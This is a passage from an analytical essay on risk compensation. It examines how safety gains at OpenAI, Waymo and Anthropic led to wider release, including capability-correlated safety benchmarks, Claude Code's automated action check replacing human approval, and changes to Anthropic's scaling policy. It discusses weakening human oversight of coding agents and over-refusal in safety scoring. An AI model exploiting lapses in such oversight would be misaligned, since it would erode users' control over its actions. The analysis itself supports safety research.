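Three questions can help distinguish between the explanations. Was risk holding back release before the improvement? Did the company cite lower risk when it decided to release more? Would a safety gain with no value to customers have had the same effect? The last question matters most, because a company may give a safety reason for a commercial decision. Nobody can rerun the decision without the product improvement, but researchers can examine what the same company did after improving a safeguard that only blocks misuse.

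Risk was clearly one reason for OpenAI's caution with GPT-3. OpenAI launched the API in 2020 as a private beta rather than a general release because it could not anticipate all the consequences. It reviewed every application before it went live, and it considered applications that let users freely generate large amounts of text especially open to misuse.

In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list, saying that "progress with safeguards" had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Its list of improvements began with the Instruct models. It also promised to expand how people could use the API as its safeguards improved, which is close to a written policy of risk compensation. For example, it still banned adult content because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, but it intended to allow some once they could.

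It is less clear that human feedback led to the decision. OpenAI also credited a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and its reviews of new applications. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI had trained earlier versions of InstructGPT only on the contractors' sample answers, without the reward model or reinforcement learning, so the full method may have played little part.

ChatGPT fits the product explanation better. According to a Forbes report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialized products, and its staff had not found it very useful. The company changed its mind after those products failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) did list a reduction in harmful and untruthful answers among its safety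 measures, but it said it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback from users.

OpenAI also didn't treat the launch of ChatGPT as a major safety decision. According to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realize it had happened. Staff who did know bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days. If OpenAI had been holding back an obviously valuable product out of fear, its staff would probably have expected more interest.

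In September 2022 OpenAI also dropped the waiting list for DALL·E, its image generator, but here the safety gain was purely a safeguard. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* says that better safety systems were "making wider availability possible today". The company had improved its filters for sexual, violent and other banned images and built new ways to detect and stop misuse. Such filters do little for most customers and refuse some of what they ask for, so usefulness poorly explains why better filters would lead to wider release.

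This is the clearest case of risk compensation of the three, if OpenAI's explanation is true. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to drop the waiting list, since rival image generators were spreading quickly and a waiting list can also ration scarce computing power. According to OpenAI (2022), more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E to make over 2 million images a day, so the list was no longer much of a restraint. Whether total harm rose depends on how much use grew. If the new filters halved the number of harmful images per user, a doubling to 3 million users would have offset the whole safety gain.

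### When a safety score measures capability

A company that releases more because its model is safer often judges safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, then compared 26 chat models' rankings on that score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

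| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 29% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

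Capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average. MT-Bench, which rewards the qualities that human feedback is meant to train, was therefore about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they called "safetywashing".

InstructGPT had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, among other tests. That result still counts in favour of human feedback, because InstructGPT was GPT-3 with extra training. The problem arises when a company compares an old model with a larger new one, since the new model would probably score higher even without any safety work.

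A model can also score higher on a safety benchmark while causing more harm. Suppose a new model gives dangerous answers half as often as the old one, but each does three times as much damage because the model is more capable. Expected harm per use rises by 50%, while a benchmark that only counts dangerous answers shows a large improvement. In the terms used earlier, the score can rise because C rose, with no change in S. If the company then releases the model more widely, it has no safety gain to offset the added risk.

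A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. More capable models make fewer accidental mistakes, which helps someone who asks about drug doses. But the score doesn't show whether the model has become safer in other ways, such as being harder to misuse.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later found similar problems in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same property. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

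Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, can also make weak models look safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on several of these benchmarks. AgentHarm scores a model by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a model that tries and fails can get the same score as one that refuses. The safest model by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which was also among the weakest on graduate-level science questions. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

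In Desai and colleagues' results, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were less closely tied to capability. These tests come closer to measuring a pure safeguard, but the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company can raise its refusal score by making its product more annoying to use, so it has a commercial reason to loosen the safeguard later.

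## Waymo's robotaxis: a developer whose harms are counted

Outsiders can check the harm done by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, much more directly than the harm done by a chatbot company. A chatbot company can raise its refusal score without anyone knowing whether fewer people came to harm. Waymo's AI drives paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel, US regulators require the company to report crashes, and it voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive. Dividing crashes by miles gives harm per mile, the measure that researchers have used on human drivers since Peltzman. Because Waymo's driver is software, the company chooses whether it drives more boldly.

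### The crash record

Waymo counts an injury crash whenever anyone inside or outside the car reports being hurt, regardless of fault. It compares the result with police records for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The table combines Waymo's figures through September 2025 with its updates for December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Each row covers all driverless miles up to its date.

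| Through | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 0.31 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 0.28 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.30 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.29 |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023, against 2.80 for human drivers. Neither figure is comparable with the later ones in the table, because in October 2024 Waymo began including injuries of unknown severity, according to its release notes, and adjusting the human figure for location. The 0.41 also represents only about three crashes in 7.1 million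 miles, so the much higher rate in the table isn't good evidence that Waymo's cars became more dangerous over the following two years.

A second peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and again found significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human benchmarks. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) lists the paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

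*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is the best independent check. The institute's researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% below the rate for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. In San Francisco the overall crash rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

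Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Waymo cites a study, still under review, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than recent models driven by people. Using recent models answers the objection that Waymo only looks good because many people drive old cars. However, the independent study ends in 2024, before the reported change in how Waymo's cars drive.

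### A more assertive driver

Waymos used to be so polite that other drivers dreaded getting stuck behind them. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that the change was "really necessary" for the service to grow in San Francisco. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past. Ludwick described this as a conflict between the rule against crossing the line and the rule against obstructing traffic.

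Some of the driving people reported is harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Bindley described another Waymo that changed lanes without signalling, and a pedestrian told her that one started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it. The evidence that Waymos roll through stop signs is weaker, because it came from a resident repeating a friend's story. Waymo replied that it designs its cars to stop completely. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxi to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins also blamed the new style for an incident in which a Waymo drove past a red light into a police standoff, but gave no evidence that the reprogramming was the cause.

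The change could cause both kinds of offset. Bolder driving may make each mile riskier, and a car that can handle crowded streets can serve more passengers.

### Freeways, school buses and recalls

Waymo also moved onto faster roads, where a mistake can do more damage. Its California permit covered freeways and all speed limits by March 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). By November 2026 the company allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

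On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted that permit after finding that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, although the order applied only to California. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in the state once earlier that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

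Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they could enter closed freeway lanes. The recall documents list 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none involved a collision or injury. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. By the end of November, Waymo had dealt with one problem and was still working on a remedy for the other.

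The dispute over school buses is about whether an earlier repair worked. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymos, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, saying a software update it had finished installing in November would keep them stopped for school buses.

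Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into that fix on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. This is good evidence that the problem continued, but the regulator has not yet ruled on whether the fix was inadequate or what caused the later incidents. A car that stops for a bus and sets off too soon may be driving too assertively, or its software may have misread the situation. The regulator is separately investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

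### Did harm per mile rise?

The rates in the table change slowly because each one includes all of Waymo's earlier driving. Subtracting one update from the next isolates the newer miles. Waymo's percentages imply 94 injury crashes through September 2025 and 183 through June 2026, so its cars had 89 more in 144 million additional miles. The rate for those miles was about 0.62 per million, down from 0.74. (The additional miles include all of Waymo's driving in Atlanta, which the earlier totals left out, but removing Atlanta barely changes the result.)

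Other measures also held steady or improved. Airbag crashes fell from 0.31 per million miles to about 0.28. The number of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone stayed at three, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. The injury rate was about 0.64 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.68 in the next and 0.53 in the one after, rather than climbing steadily as Reason's theory might suggest.

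Chance could explain the overall improvement. Given the number of crashes, the figures are compatible with anything from a 38% fall in the injury rate to a 12% rise, so a large increase is unlikely.

San Francisco should be the most informative city, since Ludwick said that growth there required the change. Waymo's injury rate there fell from 0.88 to about 0.48 per million miles. But the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison also fell, from 7.9 to about 5.6 for the newer miles, which suggests that Waymo expanded into places where everyone crashes less. Relative to human drivers, the improvement was only about 23%, based on 34 crashes before and 21 after.

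If impatient driving were hurting people, the injuries would probably occur in sideways collisions between cars and in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymos had 18 of these injury crashes in the earlier miles and 10 in the newer ones. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, rose from 8 to 15, but with so many categories, one could easily rise by chance.

This is only a rough before-and-after test. Waymo changes its software regularly, and people had noticed bolder driving by September 2025, so the earlier miles include some of that driving. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and the data end before the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. Illegally passing a school bus usually injures nobody, so the danger could grow for some time before it affected the injury rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

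The crash rate can also fall even when bolder driving offsets part of the safety gain. For example, if better software would have cut injury crashes to 0.50 per million miles with no change in driving style, bolder driving offset half of the gain.

### When more robotaxi miles mean fewer injuries

The amount of driving clearly rose. Waymo's cars were in 94 injury crashes in the company's whole history up to September 2025, and in 89 more over the next nine months. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At the same crash rate, many more people would be hurt in crashes involving its cars.

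However, total harm depends on how many of those trips replace human driving. By Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, people driving the same 144 million miles would have had about 519 injury crashes. There were about 430 fewer crashes if every Waymo mile replaced a human one, and 89 more if none did. Total harm falls if more than about 17% of Waymo's miles replace human driving.

Waymo estimated in June 2026 that it was preventing about thirteen injury crashes a week, assuming that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human. The true number is probably lower, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers and some riders would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Other riders would have taken a taxi or an Uber, and Waymo says there are no suitable public data on how often those drivers crash. If they crash half as often as the average driver, the share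 of robotaxi miles that must replace human driving for Waymo to reduce injury crashes overall doubles from 17% to 34%.

Even so, the total would rise only if most of Waymo's driving were additional. Waymo similarly says that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because 80% is roughly the share of Waymo's own miles that would have to be additional, meaning it would have to drive almost six miles for every human mile it replaced.

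In Trammell's model, wider deployment always adds danger if safety work stays the same. Robotaxis can be an exception because they may replace more dangerous human driving. An AI system that gives people a new way to cause harm has no such offsetting benefit, and few AI harms are counted well enough to calculate the net effect.

### Was the old caution making anyone safer?

The simplest alternative to risk compensation is that Waymo's cars had been driving too cautiously. A car that hesitates for no obvious reason may surprise the driver behind it, so driving more normally could prevent crashes. Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 of the 183 injury crashes through June 2026, and Waymo's advantage over people is smallest in this category, at 48%. The rate of these collisions fell from 0.35 to 0.31 per million miles after September 2025, as this explanation predicts. But the fall could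 be due to chance, and the category includes crashes in which the Waymo hit the car in front.

Waymo may also have wanted to grow whether or not its cars had become safer. This explanation fits Ludwick's reasons best, since he talked about traffic and expansion and did not say that a better safety record allowed bolder driving. Waymo would still have been compensating for risk if it accepted smaller gaps because its software had become better at judging them. That seems likely to have been one reason, because a company that depends on public trust would be unlikely to let its cars drive assertively if they judged gaps poorly. But no published evidence shows that better software led to the decision.

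Separating these explanations would require crash rates for each version of the software. Waymo combines all versions because dividing the miles among them makes the statistics less reliable. This reason is weaker now that its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, though it still applies to the rarest crashes.

A trial like the one with Munich's taxis would be better. Waymo could randomly give some cars the old, cautious settings and run them on the same streets as the others. Injuries are rare, so researchers should also count hard braking, close passes and traffic violations. They should report freeway driving separately, and could survey riders about how they would otherwise have travelled. Waymo's internal safety reviews might show whether managers loosened the old limits because the cars had improved.

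The federal reporting system cannot provide most of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found it inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that discloses its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the others' crash rates.

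## Coding agents that no longer ask permission for each action

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether better software led the company to let its cars drive more assertively. The link is easier to see with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic cited the safety record of a newer safeguard when it changed that default. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check that users previously had to turn on now replaces the approval requests, letting safe actions go ahead and blocking dangerous ones. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 14 August for most individual and small-team plans. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand.

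Approval requests let the user stop a harmful command. They also make the agent wait for an answer, so a user who relies on them cannot leave it working overnight.

### What approval by hand was worth

Users approved 97% of the requests, but that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people may turn down a plan because they want something else built.

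Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

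Anthropic could have added the check and kept asking for permission. In the experiment, using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, because people refused only six that the check allowed. Removing human approval therefore reduced protection very little.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers may be more careful with code they care about, but there is some reason to doubt that they are much more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers of systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misremember their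 habits. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more selective, giving blanket approval for routine work but keeping passwords or sensitive code off-limits.

Many users had already stopped approving actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. By June, almost half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of them had rules that allowed almost anything. Their share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which is the drift that Rasmussen described.

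### Longer runs and more code

Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers who use the check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge new code into a shared project). Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies about how they used the extra freedom. Kai Zhou, of the self-driving company Nuro, now runs three or four sessions at once. Zhou started one agent at 10 p.m., let it work until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Before the check existed, Nuro's engineers hated approving commands, but the company thought it was too dangerous to let them skip approval. The safeguard removed a binding restraint, though one imposed by the customer rather than the AI developer.

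Martin Emde, of the software company Gusto, said that seeing the check block the right actions "gives us the confidence to move quickly". People rarely describe their own risk compensation so openly. But Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so they may not be typical. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers broader support. They asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which suggests that fear of what an agent might do holds some users back.

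But the check also saves people from repeatedly clicking "approve". As with training on human feedback, the safety improvement also made the product better, so users might have produced more code even if they thought the danger was unchanged. People who had already turned off permission requests would provide a cleaner test. The check makes them safer without saving them any clicks, so if they began giving their agents riskier work, convenience could not explain the change.

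Chad Kunsman, also at Gusto, still approves each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves.

### How much more work would cancel the gain?

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check.

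Suppose total harm was 6.3 units under manual approval, and the check would reduce it to 2.4 for the same amount of work, a safety gain of 3.9. If harm grows in proportion to output, 25% more output raises it to 2.4 × 1.25, or 3.0. Harm has then fallen by 3.3 instead of 3.9, so the extra output offsets about 15% of the gain (1 − 3.3/3.9). Output would have to reach about 2.6 times its original level (6.3 ÷ 2.4) to cancel the gain.

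| Growth in activity | Total harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0% |
| 25% more | 3.0 | 15% |
| Twice as much | 4.8 | 62% |
| 2.6 times as much | 6.3 | 100% |
| Three times as much | 7.2 | 123% |

The biggest uncertainty is that the harm rates describe only flagged sessions. Anthropic did not say what share of all sessions its systems flagged under each arrangement. If they flagged 1% of sessions with manual approval and 2% of sessions with the check, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 4.8 of every 10,000 with the check. The safety gain would then be much smaller, and 25% more activity would offset 80% of it. If they flagged a smaller share of sessions with the check than with manual approval, the offset would be below 15%.

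Users also had to opt in to the check when Anthropic collected these data. Those who did may have been more skilled than other users, which would make the check look more protective than it is. They may also have been more productive to begin with, in which case the check caused less than the full 25% increase in output.

Pull requests are only a rough measure of how much an agent does that could go wrong, since one might correct a spelling mistake and another might rebuild a payment system. The extra code may also come from longer sessions. The 2.4% already includes any harm that longer sessions add, so multiplying it by 1.25 would count some of the extra work twice. But longer sessions would also hide part of the offset. If the check would have cut the rate to 1.9% had people kept working as before, the safety gain was 4.4, and a final total of 3.0 means that 25% of that gain was offset.

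### Why the old protection matters

The 15% is low partly because habitual approval had given so little protection. In the experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while the check let through 11%. At those rates, 25% more activity would offset only about 4% of the safety gain, and activity would have to rise to almost eight times its original level to cancel the gain.

If people had caught 80% of the dangerous commands, the same check and the same increase in activity would give an offset of about 31%, and activity would only have to reach 1.8 times its original level to cancel the gain. If they had caught 89%, the check would not have improved safety, and any extra activity would have increased harm.

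Anthropic said it had spent months testing whether the check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. That was a low standard, and it covered only the safety of individual decisions, not how many more actions an agent will take once nobody has to approve them. The check easily met the standard, so a company that later loosened the check would be giving up a safeguard that worked much better than the one it replaced.

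Comparing the check with manual approval may understate the safety gain. Users were already turning off permission requests, so without the check, more of them would probably have been working with no protection by the end of 2026.

### How long people let agents run

The ninefold increase in time between interruptions shows that people supervise Claude less continuously, but not how much more work it does. A request for approval is itself an interruption, so removing the requests lengthens the gaps even if the agent does the same work. The increase therefore does not establish that the break-even of 2.6 has been passed.

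Before the default changed, agents were also working for longer at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical one stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady rather than jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were growing more confident or ambitious as well as getting better tools.

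New users let Claude act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which keeps some protection, but not when an agent works unattended until 5 a.m.

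The type of work was also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that the share spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. A mistake in running software can do more damage than a mistake in a draft, and a count of pull requests would not capture this intensity offset. However, these changes came before the new default, so the default cannot have caused them.

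Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were also giving it longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, so they are rough. The trend at a second company suggests that agents would have taken on longer work even without Anthropic's new default, so only the growth that the check caused should count towards its offset.

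The check is also the default inside Anthropic, so the company's staff may show where this leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so some now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

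This could increase the offset by weakening a second safeguard, the review of finished code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. If people examine each piece of code less carefully as output rises, harm will grow faster than output, and activity will cancel the safety gain before it has grown 2.6 times.

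In October, Anthropic said it would make the check the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, extending it beyond programming. The safety figures in its announcement come only from Claude Code, where users can often restore an earlier version of a file. Users cannot undo some actions outside programming, such as sending an email. At Garner Health, one of the companies Vorwerck visited, the manager of platform engineering had already set the check not to approve messages to other people.

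## Company release rules: is there a target level of risk?

Before removing approval requests from Claude Code, Anthropic asked whether the replacement was at least as safe as an average user. Companies need a broader standard when they decide whether to release a whole model. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they need before training or releasing more dangerous models. These frameworks offer a chance to test Wilde's theory, because a company could use one to state the target level of risk that homeostasis requires.

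### How a ceiling uses up a safety gain

Suppose harm equals C/S and a company's rules cap it at 0.4. When S is 5, the company can release a system with C = 2. If safety work doubles S to 10 and the company releases nothing new, harm falls to 0.2. But the rules now allow C = 4, which would return harm to 0.4. A company that always releases the highest C its rules allow will offset the entire safety gain while still following those rules.

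A ceiling sets only a maximum, so the company can also stay below it. If it cannot build anything beyond C = 3, harm is 0.3 and the offset is 50%. The ceiling also rules out offsets above 100%, such as the 178% in Trammell's example.

Harm is hard to measure in advance, so a framework may use steps instead. In the table, the stepped rule allows C to rise to 2 once S reaches 5, to 4 once S reaches 10, and to 8 once S reaches 20. The company releases as much as it can under each rule.

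| S | C under a ceiling of 0.4 | Harm | C under steps | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 |

Under a stepped release rule, safety gains reduce harm until the company reaches the next step, where added risk cancels them all at once. The measured offset would therefore be zero at S = 8 and 100% at S = 10.

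### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. In its policy, Anthropic defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic repeated in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The goal was to keep risk below "acceptable levels", but Anthropic did not define those levels numerically.

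The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The policy did lead to better safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set, called ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. Under a stepped rule, the desire for more C can therefore produce more S, because the company builds the safeguard in order to release the model. This reverses the order that risk compensation assumes, in which S increases first.

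Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard that month so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The reasoning may be correct, but the change shows how a company can meet a requirement partly by redefining it.

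### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total danger depends on all developers. It says that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

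Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It said that the US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety rules, and that some safeguards more capable models would need, such as security against the best state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time they finished.

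The measurement problem matters most for homeostasis, because a company can't hold risk at a target level if it can't tell whether risk is above or below that level. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to interpret its measurements as showing lower risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and an actual pause would have been a convincing warning, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies release won't get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would mostly be evaluating itself.

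They still came to see the change as reasonable. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to fall behind its rivals or use the exception, and using the exception would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Admitting that it might not pause seemed better than either. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was making a promise it couldn't back out of.

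Williams and Freund were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If they were right, the old ceiling was weaker than it looked, and removing it changed the company's behaviour less than the wording suggests.

### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

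Weighing risks against benefits is much closer to Peltzman's theory than to Wilde's. In the example above, a company with S = 10 could not release a system with C = 6, because harm would be 0.6. If it weighed risks against benefits, it could release the system if it thought the benefits were large enough. As AI becomes more useful, the acceptable risk can rise. The company judging the benefits also earns money from the release, so it has a reason to estimate them generously.

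Anthropic still keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and has published stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. But its policy contains no numerical limit on risk. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe the expected harm from known misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low" and severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". Those words could describe a risk of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, so they cannot show whether risk rose or fell between two reports. Aviation regulators, by comparison, expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours.

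Some of Anthropic's other goals are easier to check. For example, it planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But this is a target for S, and harm can still rise if C grows faster.

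The capability thresholds are partly measurable too, but they keep changing. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Under version 3.0, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one would cross the threshold for automated AI research. Since July, the pace of AI progress crosses that threshold only if it is speeding up or looks set to. A steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold. Anthropic changed the pace rule because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace may not indicate. But if a company can revise its thresholds whenever its models approach them, outsiders can't use those thresholds to test whether it returns to a fixed level of risk.

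### Rules that depend on rivals

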